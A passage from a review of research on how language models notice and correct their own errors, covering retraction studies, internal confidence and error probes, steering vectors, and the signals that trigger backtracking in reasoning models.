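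Relabelling made no significant difference to the final answers. Even without it, the models often gave the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Every condition in Chen and colleagues' experiment included a new turn and a request to check. The label may therefore mainly affect whether a model's response identifies an error, and the new turn may account for much of the improvement in Tsui's scores.

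*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that the turn matters. The researchers cut off failed solutions from Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model, at various points and had it continue. Its success rate changed little when they added text to its own output, whether that text was "Wait", the word "turtle" or an instruction to try another method. The rate rose substantially when they presented the added text as a new user message. Their result for "Wait" differs from Tsui's, but they tested a reasoning model, which already writes the word often, and used the model's own mistakes rather than injected ones.

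### The models' own mistakes

There is a strong case that models have an unused ability to correct injected errors, because a model that corrects an error when it comes from a user has the knowledge to correct that error. The case is weaker for errors the model makes itself, since the misunderstanding that caused the error could mislead the model again when the same error comes from a user.

Tsui took mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers, and presented them as a user's mistakes. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had reached the right answer for 65.2% and 89.5%, respectively, of the injected errors in grade-school problems.

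Part of this difference comes from the difficulty of the problems. Without the two hardest sets of mathematics problems, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of their mathematical mistakes. Tsui treats the results as a lower bound on how many mistakes the models had the knowledge to fix, because they may have been able to fix some of the others too. But the experiment gives no evidence that small models have the knowledge to fix most of their natural errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised many more of their false claims in the snowballing study, where they had to check one simple claim at a time rather than solve the whole problem.

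Theron used problems that each model could sometimes solve. Of 2,017 solutions containing an error, 231 (about 11%) still ended with the right answer. Theron also tested whether hints helped the models when they continued from their first wrong step. The models had been writing a confidence percentage after every step, so one hint changed that percentage to 10%. Another added "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k was the number of the wrong step. The table gives the percentage of right final answers.

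| Model | No hint | Confidence set to 10% | Wrong step pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 20.8 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 |

These results show that the models also have an unused ability to correct natural errors, since both hints raised every model's score without explaining what was wrong. More than half of the continuations still failed after the wrong step had been pointed out, so correcting an error can be difficult even once it has been found.

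Phi-4 was the strongest of the four models at mathematics but recovered least often without a hint. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompted correction, with weaker models fixing their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper proposes that stronger models avoid shallow errors, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. Phi-4's results fit this idea only in part. It recovered more often than the other models when a hint identified the wrong step, which suggests that many of its errors were fixable but had gone unnoticed. This comparison rests on only 25 of Phi-4's solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for its 43.0% recovery rate runs from 24% to 62%.

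Low confidence also reduces accuracy when the preceding steps are correct. Theron set the confidence after correct steps to either 10% or 95%. At the lower setting, the share of solutions that stayed correct fell from 92.6% to 89.1% for Qwen, from 81.8% to 68.8% for Llama, from 69.7% to 62.1% for Mistral and from 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4. When the prompt also told the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence was below 50%, Llama's loss grew to 22.8 percentage points.

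Warnings therefore help only if the share that are right exceeds $c/(g+c)$, where a warning adds $g$ points of accuracy after a wrong step and removes $c$ points after a correct one. For Llama, accuracy under the low setting was 10.2 points higher than under the high one after errors and 13.0 points lower after correct steps, so at least 56% of warnings would have to be right. The threshold was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. The models' stated confidence couldn't provide such a warning, since it averaged at least 95% at the first wrong step in all four.

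## Internal signals of error and how they lead to retraction

To retract an answer, a model must reject text that it has just scored above every alternative. Kumaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from neuroscience between first-order systems, which have only the scores that selected the answer, and second-order systems, which also evaluate the finished answer.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Sydney" because that answer scores 0.5 and "Canberra" scores 0.4. A second-order system could then rank "Canberra" higher when it evaluates the question and the finished answer together.

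A first-order system can never rate another answer above the one it gave, but it can still detect a likely error, because even the top answer is probably wrong if its probability is only 30%. The key question is whether the probabilities from the writing stage explain which answers a model later rejects.

### The signal at the line break

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), traced where a model's stated confidence comes from. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. Because the request came last, it couldn't affect the model's activity at the line break.

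Steering the activity at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, while steering one token later had no effect. Patching in line-break activity from a low-confidence question also lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one. Steering, patching or ablating the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained 38%. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, and to retrieve that evaluation when a prompt asks for its confidence. Most of these results also held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although ablating the line break alone had little effect because the reasoning trace carried similar information.

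In the later paper, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same activity predicts what Gemma does about a wrong answer. They showed Gemma the answer, asked it to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct, and then asked the original question again. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor for questions Gemma first answered wrongly.

| What is predicted | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Outward signals combined | Line-break probe |
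|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma flags the error | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes the answer | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is right | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

In the last two rows, the combined signals include how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N.

Across all questions, token probabilities predict whether an answer is right (AUROC 0.76) about as well as stated confidence does (0.74). But they barely predict which errors Gemma flags, so the flagging must depend mainly on something else, which is strong evidence against a first-order account. The wording and length of the questions and answers don't explain the probe's success either, since a classifier using just those features reached only 0.564 across all questions.

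The probe is much weaker at predicting which revisions succeed. Its score of 0.614 is above chance, while the outward signals are useless, so the activity contains some information about whether Gemma can fix the error. The score was 0.679 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 for Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But a probe trained on either of Gemma's tasks was close to chance on the other, so the experiments give no evidence of a general signal that an error is fixable.

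To test whether the line-break signal affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer from the model by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on $d'$, a statistic that is 0 when there is no such ability. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in a single middle layer, raised $d'$ to 0.89. Restoring the next token's activity had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict there too.

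The line-break activity is therefore enough to produce a verdict, but it isn't necessary. Ablating it alone had no effect, probably because the last token of the answer carries similar information. In some middle layers, ablating both did more damage than ablating the last token alone.

### How many errors the model flags

Gemma's first answers were correct 75.5% of the time, and it endorsed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would endorse about 740 correct ones and 167 wrong ones, and would not endorse about 15 correct ones and 78 wrong ones.

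| Gemma's verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 740 | 167 | 907 |
| Flagged as wrong | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Total | 755 | 245 | 1,000 |

Gemma flags 78 of the 245 errors (about 32%), and 78 of its 93 flags (about 84%) are correct. A flag is therefore strong evidence of an error. An endorsement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, raising the probability only from 75.5% to about 82%.

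Flagging an error usually led Gemma to revise its answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were right.

Gemma rejected wrong answers more often when it had not written them. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It endorsed 11% of answers that were clearly wrong but on topic, and 2% of answers on an unrelated subject. Gemma had probably answered most of those questions correctly itself, so it usually had a better answer than GPT-4o's. It often lacked a better answer to the questions it had got wrong, so the gap needn't reflect a bias towards its own answers.

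All these verdicts came from prompting a model to check an answer. Kumaran and colleagues also recorded the activity while Gemma read its answer in a new prompt, under the label "Your answer", rather than while writing it. They suggest, but don't test, that reasoning models may have learned to act on the same signal at intermediate answers, which would trigger backtracking.

### Retraction without a request to check

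Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction without asking the model to check its answer. A model retracts an answer when it acknowledges that the answer it has just given is wrong, whether or not it then gives a right one.

Yang and Jia used two kinds of questions. Birthplace questions asked for a person with a given profession and place of birth, such as a politician born in New York City. Celebrity questions named a parent and asked for a child, which is hard for models even when they can name that child's parent. Yang and Jia sampled answers from each model, then checked separately what the model knew about them. If it had answered Hillary Clinton, for example, they asked it where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to reject every error in the test.

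The researchers then placed the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Birthplace recall | Birthplace precision | Celebrity recall | Celebrity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
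| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but on the birthplace questions they were usually right when they did. About half of the birthplace answers were wrong, so random retractions would have had a precision of about 50%. Some of the celebrity results are less impressive. Olmo's celebrity test contained 1,000 wrong answers and 209 right ones, so random retractions would have had a precision of 83%. Olmo's precision was 88.2%, based on 17 retractions, of which 15 were correct.

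Recall varies between chat models and with the wording of the question. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions, with a precision of 91.3%. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose from 25.8% to 46.1% when the question began "Can you name", and fell to 5.8% when it ended with "Just name one." That instruction may make the model less likely to add anything after the name, including a retraction.

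### What predicts a retraction

These models failed to retract most errors that they had the knowledge to reject. Their internal activity might have represented these answers as wrong without the output showing it, or it might have represented them as right. Yang and Jia tested this with a probe for "belief", their term for the model's internal judgement of an answer at that moment. They trained the probe on right and wrong answers from three other question sets, which contained no retractions, then applied it to the models' answers in the retraction test.

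The probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in the retraction test, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. This supports the view that the models usually failed to retract because their internal activity represented the wrong answer as right. Simple uncertainty doesn't explain the retractions. Three measures of it, based on token probabilities or on disagreement between repeated answers, predicted Llama's retractions barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533.

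Yang and Jia then built a steering vector from the right and wrong answers in the other question sets and applied it only at the last token of the answer. Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of all answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero.

This is causal evidence that the signal controls retraction, but steering didn't make the models better at finding errors, because the vector changes a model's judgement whether or not the answer is right. When steered towards "wrong", Llama retracted 92.7% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions, but only 51.6% of the answers it retracted were wrong, so it must also have retracted about 87% of the right ones.

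The result also suggests that retraction is more than a habit of phrasing. If it were only that, a vector built from examples of retraction should control it best, but in Llama such a vector worked less well than the belief vector. The retraction vector's recall on the birthplace questions was 73.2%, and it produced odd continuations, such as naming the friend or son of the person in the answer.

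### How the signal changes what comes next

One way the signal can lead to a retraction is that the model keeps writing instead of ending its reply. The table shows how often each model stopped immediately after answering a birthplace question.

| Model | No steering | Steered towards "wrong" | Steered towards "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.3% | 2.7% | 43.1% |
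| Olmo 2 7B | 5.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When steered towards "wrong", the models tended to add facts such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the conflict with the question. But early stopping can explain only part of the low recall, because without steering, Qwen and Olmo almost always wrote more and still retracted few errors.

Yang and Jia separated the effects by adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue. Llama's recall on birthplace questions rose from 25.8% to 57.4%, while its precision fell from 90.1% to 82.5%. Recall on celebrity questions hardly changed. Tsui's experiments with "Wait" left open whether a neutral word would also help, and here the effect depended on the type of question. With "is" in place, steering in one direction still raised Llama's recall on birthplace questions to 97.2%, and steering in the other lowered it to 32.1%, so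 steering must do more than prevent an early stop.

The other route is through attention. Attention weights determine how much a later token takes from each earlier position, and value vectors determine what information it receives. Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" added, copying the weights from the run steered towards "wrong" raised Llama's recall on birthplace questions only from 57.4% to 59.4%. Copying the value vectors at the last token of the answer raised it to 97.8%, about as high as full steering. The signal therefore works mainly by changing the information later tokens receive from the answer, and much less by making them attend to it more. On celebrity questions, copying the value vectors gave a recall of 55.7%, compared with 82.3% for full steering, so other components also contribute.

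Yang and Jia also tried the vector on 188 grade-school mathematics problems that Llama had answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token, and they steered that token and the nine before it. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right answer on 37.8% of the problems. On one problem, Llama began to calculate the remaining 60% of a download, then wrote that the download had to restart from the beginning. But steering towards "right" also fixed 17.6%, so the direction of steering accounts for only about 20 percentage points of the gain. The method also needed another model to find the error.

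### When the signal tracks the truth

Both studies found a signal of the model's current judgement, which influences what the model writes next and matches the truth only some of the time. The belief probe barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The line-break probe is excellent at predicting error detection, but the AUROCs in the table above measure how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often mistaken. Across all questions, the line-break probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

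How well the signal matches the truth probably depends on what the check requires. A trivia answer can often be checked against one remembered fact. To reject Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, the model has to recall her birthplace and compare it with the question, all by the end of her name. It can recall the birthplace when asked separately, but may not do so while answering the original question. Once it has written the birthplace, the conflict is in the text. That would explain why adding "is" helped with birthplace questions, although neither study varied only the kind of check.

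Kumaran and colleagues' sentence task also shows that the signal can fail to track whether an answer is correct. For answers of "neutral", meaning that neither sentence settles whether the other is true, Gemma's $d'$ was only 0.53. Among the answers it endorsed, Gemma even stated higher average confidence in the wrong ones than in the right ones.

Yang and Jia's choice of examples makes the gap look larger. They deliberately kept errors that the model could contradict elsewhere, where its knowledge had failed to affect its answer. They also added right answers that the model hadn't produced. Because they trained their probe on other question sets, its weak performance doesn't show that the models had no information about the truth. A probe trained on the same kinds of questions might have found more. When they fine-tuned the models to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, the original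 probe tracked the truth better.

### Arithmetic checks that compare digits

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe a check that runs before the model has computed the fact it needs. They asked four small chat models to judge whether simple arithmetic solutions were valid. In some of the invalid solutions only the sum was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others the same wrong number also appeared in the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They counted a model as correct on a pair of solutions only if it rejected the one with the error and accepted the one without.

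| Model | Wrong sum, right final answer | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models could calculate every sum correctly, but they relied on what the paper calls consistency heads to check solutions. Attention heads are units in a layer that draw information from earlier positions, and these heads compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer. If the digits match, the check passes, even when both numbers are wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from a solution with mismatched numbers, strengthened them, and inserted them while the model judged a solution with the same error in both places. All four models then detected many more of these errors.

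The comparison happens in the lower to middle layers, but the correct sum mostly becomes readable only in higher layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the researchers took activity from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on errors that appeared in both places rose by about 81 percentage points.

In a transformer, early layers normally can't read what late layers have computed, even at earlier positions. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it down and then processes the new token. This may be another reason why continuing to write helps a model catch an error, since a comparison that failed the first time can succeed once the missing fact is in the text.

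The finding may also help explain why models recover from injected errors more often than from their own. A consistency check can detect an injected number that conflicts with the surrounding text, but it can miss a wrong number that the model produced and carried forward, because the later numbers match it. The evidence comes from small models, single-digit sums and prompted judgements, and larger models may check arithmetic differently.

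Even a reliable signal of an error may not predict whether the model recovers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong results into two- to four-step arithmetic problems and tested four small models, one of them with its reasoning mode both off and on. In every case, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered contexts with an AUROC above 0.98, but among the altered contexts it was near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

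The probe may be detecting a number that looks out of place, rather than the result of redoing the sum. Most of its signal appeared after a single layer, which is very early for a model to have recalculated anything. But the signal isn't limited to one kind of error, because the probe also worked on kinds that were missing from its training data. When the researchers used the probe to trigger an instruction to recheck, the instruction made right solutions wrong at about the same rate as it corrected wrong ones.

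### Probes of intermediate answers in reasoning models

A reasoning model often proposes several answers before it finishes, so researchers can look for an error signal at many points. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and used another model to extract the answer from each chunk and mark it right or wrong. They trained a small classifier to predict this label from the last layer's activity at the end of the chunk, and found that a linear probe was often sufficient.

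Probes for correctness on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, had an AUROC of 0.82 on grade-school mathematics, 0.84 on competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The AUROC for the largest Qwen model tested exceeded 0.9 on a harder mathematics competition, but that test had only 104 chunks. Probes trained on one kind of mathematics often worked on another, but those trained on mathematics scored only 0.56 to 0.63 on the logic puzzles, so they don't detect a universal signal of correctness.

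Probes worked much worse on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, even when the researchers compared only final answers. Training on long reasoning traces may therefore strengthen the signal or make it easier to read. We can't tell from this comparison which part of the training is responsible.

The signal appears before the model has written the intermediate answer. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at its best point. However, about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC, which doesn't reward guessing the more common label, also improved as the model got closer to the answer.

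An early signal may be a forecast of success, since it can't detect an error that the model hasn't yet made. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that early activity adds little to predictions of success after accounting for question difficulty. However, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that in reasoning models the signal is present within the first few tokens, even after balancing the problems by difficulty. Problems balanced this way may still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem avoids these differences, so it gives better evidence of error detection.

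Reasoning models don't make full use of whatever the probe detects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stopped a trace once the probe's estimate that an intermediate answer was right reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.85, it used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%. The model had therefore often kept checking answers that could already be predicted from its internal activity to be probably right. This fits the finding that much backtracking follows correct answers.

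Knowing whether an answer is right also differs from knowing when to backtrack. *ChainSearch* (2026), which studies reasoning on an artificial search task, points out that a model may have to return to an earlier state because no solution is possible from the current one. This can happen even when every step so far is valid. The paper also notes that Zhang, Chen and colleagues didn't use steering to test whether their correctness signal affects the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues come closer to that test by steering confidence in reasoning models.

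## What triggers backtracking in reasoning models

The computation that leads a reasoning model to write "Wait" starts before the word, sometimes a whole sentence earlier. Researchers have found several directions in the residual stream that make backtracking more or less frequent when added during generation. Most of these directions seem to represent how well the reasoning is going, and they track the model's confidence more closely than its mistakes.

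### A direction that works a sentence early

Much of this research uses steering vectors of the kind described earlier, called difference-of-means vectors. For activity $h$ at two sets of token positions, $P$ and $Q$, the formula is:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} h_i$$

Anything the two sets share cancels out, so $v$ contains all the differences between them, including unintended ones. For example, if the positions in $P$ tend to come later in a trace than those in $Q$, $v$ will partly represent how late a position is in the trace.

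In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues applied this method to 300 traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. $P$ contained positions shortly before those sentences, and $Q$ covered the whole dataset. The vector worked best when $P$ used positions 8 to 13 tokens before the reversal and activity from around layer 10 of 32. In "So the grooming comes to 70 dollars in total. Wait", that window would fall on roughly the first three words. A vector computed from the reversal itself worked less well.

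They then ran the same traces through Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that the reasoning model was trained from, and built a second vector from its activity. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions almost always score close to 0. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack to a similar degree, but neither made the base model backtrack.

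Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that reasoning training taught the model to act on it. Their conclusion is convincing for the word "Wait". But they measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so they would have missed any backtracking that the base model expressed without those words.

The researchers tested whether the vector causes backtracking simply by raising the probability of "Wait". They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it directly promotes. The vector from the base model didn't promote backtracking words. Some vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

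Adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activity, and using vectors from passages of deduction or problem setup all had much smaller effects. Random noise, however, made "Wait" somewhat more common while leaving the text coherent. The model may respond to a disturbance in its activity as if its reasoning had gone wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

The direction is a poor detector of backtracking because it is active on many tokens throughout a trace, including where no reversal follows, and some reversals happen without it. Steering with it also triggers backtracking only at moderate strengths, not small ones. The researchers therefore suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger a reversal. Their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive.

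### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) started from a concept in reinforcement learning rather than from examples of backtracking. That concept is value, the reward an agent can expect from its current state onward. They asked whether Qwen3 8B keeps a similar running estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

To find such an estimate, the researchers needed text in which the chances of success clearly improve at a known moment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule. For the dash rule, the player's next paragraph might include "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The value axis is the average activity after the player works out the rule minus the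 average activity before.

The axis distinguished "after" from "before" with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules not used to construct it. But "after" always comes later in the paragraph, so a vector that represented position could also do well on this test. Tasks with no hidden rule provide better evidence.

On 455 competition mathematics questions, traces that backtracked at least once had lower average values than traces that never did, even when compared at the same point in the text. The value also dropped sharply just before a trace backtracked. Steering towards high value reduced the share of traces that backtracked, and steering towards low value increased it.

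Steering also changed Qwen's answers about its own work. Steering towards high value produced more "yes" answers when Qwen was asked whether a partial solution would reach the right answer, and fewer when it was asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes". On programming problems, steering towards high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments, while steering towards low value led to long solutions with rambling comments.

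Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models on mazes and derived a punishment vector and a reward vector from them. Steering with the punishment vector caused excessive backtracking, refusals and expressions of uncertainty. Steering had the same effects on the models before the maze training, so the training didn't create the axis.

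### Confidence and commitment

The value axis comes from a guessing game, so it is only indirect evidence of how a model decides whether to keep an answer. Cheng and colleagues studied that decision directly in Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3 32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each time a model proposed an answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. Their confidence direction is the difference in means between 100 proposals with high ratings and 100 with low ones.

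They also built a commitment direction from the behaviour itself, by subtracting the average activity at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. The table shows the effect of subtracting or adding each direction at a single token. The first two columns give the change in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word, and the last two give the change in stated confidence.

| Model and direction | Backtracking, subtracted | Backtracking, added | Confidence, subtracted | Confidence, added |
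|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, confidence | +0.361 | −0.224 | −3.50 | +1.22 |
| Olmo, commitment | +0.258 | −0.298 | −0.47 | +0.61 |
| Qwen, confidence | +0.423 | −0.222 | −3.28 | +1.00 |
| Qwen, commitment | +0.399 | −0.242 | −0.63 | +0.60 |
| R1-Distill, confidence | +0.403 | −0.341 | −5.20 | +0.89 |
| R1-Distill, commitment | +0.432 | −0.382 | −0.29 | +0.27 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction derived from backtracking itself. About half of the 500 test sentences were final proposals, which a backtracking word rarely follows, so the probability of a backtracking word must have averaged only about a third before the intervention. Adding the confidence direction removed most of that probability.

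In the reverse transfer test, the commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. The upward effects look more similar than they are because many ratings were already near the maximum of 9. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so they are almost entirely separate.

These interventions are strong; the largest adds a vector as long as the average activity vector at that layer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's activity may never move that far along this direction on its own.

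They also ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that the confidence prompt only measured how likely the model was to write "Wait" next. A vector built from that probability steered backtracking best of all but hardly changed stated confidence, so confidence and that probability are different. The second was that the direction represented position, since confidence tends to rise over a trace. When the researchers matched the high- and low-confidence examples by position, the average position gap between the groups fell by 83%, but the effect on backtracking fell by only about 11%.

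Steering a single token shows only its effect on the next word, so the researchers also steered every new token as the models continued from an earlier answer proposal. They chose steering strengths that kept accuracy nearly unchanged. Averaged over the three models, adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens, and subtracting it lengthened the response by 2,511. The models made 2.0 to 6.2 fewer answer proposals with the direction added and 3.3 to 6.0 more with it subtracted.

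On one competition problem, Olmo wrote that it couldn't find a better configuration, gave the correct answer of 107, and then wrote that the answer might be smaller. With the confidence direction added, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and stopped. Steering changed both the reason it gave for the answer and whether it stopped.

Weak steering from the start shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but it could make the model too confident while it was still choosing an approach. Olmo's score on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct answers out of 120. The score was 79.2% when steering began after 5,000 tokens.

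Confident wording affected the next word less than steering along the internal direction did. Replacing a proposal with a confidently worded one hardly changed the probability of a backtracking word in Olmo and Qwen and lowered it slightly in R1-Distill. Strong steering at the last token of the original sentence cut that probability by around half or more in all three models. However, adding a confident sentence after the proposal was better than steering at making the model end its reasoning within 128 tokens. A second statement of the answer is common just before a model stops, and the models may have responded to that pattern.

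### From a general assessment to a particular word

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the last token before "wait" in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Ward and colleagues also used. They trained a crosscoder on this reasoning model and its base version. A crosscoder is a network that breaks down the activity of two models into a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at any one token.

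They then estimated how much each of the 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "wait". If $M(x)$ is that probability after the text $x$, the contribution of feature $f_j$ is the amount lost when it is zero:

$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

The researchers kept the 50 features with the largest positive contributions and the 50 with the largest negative ones. The positive features were mostly active in familiar backtracking text, on tokens such as "wait" and "But". Steering strongly with some of them produced only "wait wait wait", so these features seem to act almost directly on word choice and may have no broader meaning. Steering with another positive feature made the model recall irrelevant facts.

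The negative features were more varied. Some were active when the model was finishing its reasoning. Steering with others made the model go back to its initial approach or repeat that it didn't know. The test problem was to find three primes that add up to 100. Adding one feature made the model conclude its reasoning, while subtracting it made the model write "Wait a second, hold on" and look for another possibility. The researchers tried all 100 features on this one problem, so their labels for individual features are tentative.

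A low probability of "wait" can therefore mean that the model is about to stop or that it is about to start over in different words. This is consistent with a test on 100 mathematics problems, in which steering with three of the negative features for the first 100 tokens made responses 21% to 39% longer and left accuracy within three percentage points of its original 81%. Steering with one positive feature made responses 45% longer and reduced accuracy to 61%.

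Together, these studies suggest that a general assessment forms first and later layers turn it into a particular word. The direction that Ward and colleagues found at layer 10 causes backtracking without promoting any backtracking word, while some features at layer 15 of the same model promote "wait" directly. In the three larger models, the confidence direction has its greatest effect on backtracking in the middle layers, while the commitment direction remains effective up to the last layers. The logit lens links Olmo's confidence direction to words such as "questionable" and "flawless", and its commitment direction to "However", "But" and the tag that ends the reasoning.

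### Predicting a reversal before it starts

If a model's internal state changes before its text does, a probe of that state should be able to predict backtracking. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* compared linear probes with predictors that use only the visible text. The text-only predictors reached an AUROC of up to 0.80, so the visible text contains much of the information needed to predict backtracking. The probes did better, both at detecting backtracking in the current chunk and at predicting that it would begin in the next one. The best probe predicted 47% of these onsets, with false alarms on 5% of the other chunks.

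That is well above chance, but most alarms would probably still be false. Suppose backtracking begins after 50 of 1,000 chunks. The probe would predict about 24 of those cases and raise about 48 false alarms, so only a third of its alarms would be correct.

Reversals also tend to cluster, which makes the result harder to interpret. *The Shape of Overthinking* found that in traces with wrong answers, the more severe reversals persist and cluster late. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the model has entered a stretch of repeated revision. This would still be information about the model's internal state, but it wouldn't identify what triggered the first reversal.

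### Sensor, evaluator, gate and output stage

*Backtracking is Decorative* divides the process that leads a model to write "Wait" into four parts. A gate combines the outputs of a sensor and an evaluator of whether the reasoning is correct. When the gate triggers a reversal, an actuator produces the word. The sensor, evaluator and actuator already exist in the base model, and reinforcement learning adds the gate.

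This would explain why the base-model direction doesn't make the base model backtrack. The direction could be an input to the gate, and without a gate it wouldn't trigger backtracking. However, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained to imitate traces, with no reinforcement learning of its own, so if it has such a gate, imitation must also be able to create one.

The paper also reports that low-rank steering, which changes activity along only a few directions, doesn't reproduce the gate, while changes across many directions at once do. This need not conflict with the other studies, which changed the amount of backtracking with a single direction, because a single direction can push on an input to the gate, or on the output stage, without reproducing the gate. A model could therefore respond strongly to a confidence vector even though no single vector can install that response in a base model.

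The paper's other main result is that roughly half of the reversals can be removed without reducing accuracy. This held in several model families and beyond mathematics, so the evidence for it is broader than the evidence for the full four-part circuit, which comes from only one model.

### One signal or several

The directions in these studies have similar effects, but they came from different comparisons and mostly from different models.

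| Direction | Sets compared | Effect on stated confidence | Relation to backtracking without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Tokens before a reversal, and all traces | Not established | Weak |
| Value axis | After and before success in a guessing game | Strong | Drops just before a reversal |
| Confidence | High and low stated confidence | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Commitment | Final and earlier answer proposals | Weak | Strong |

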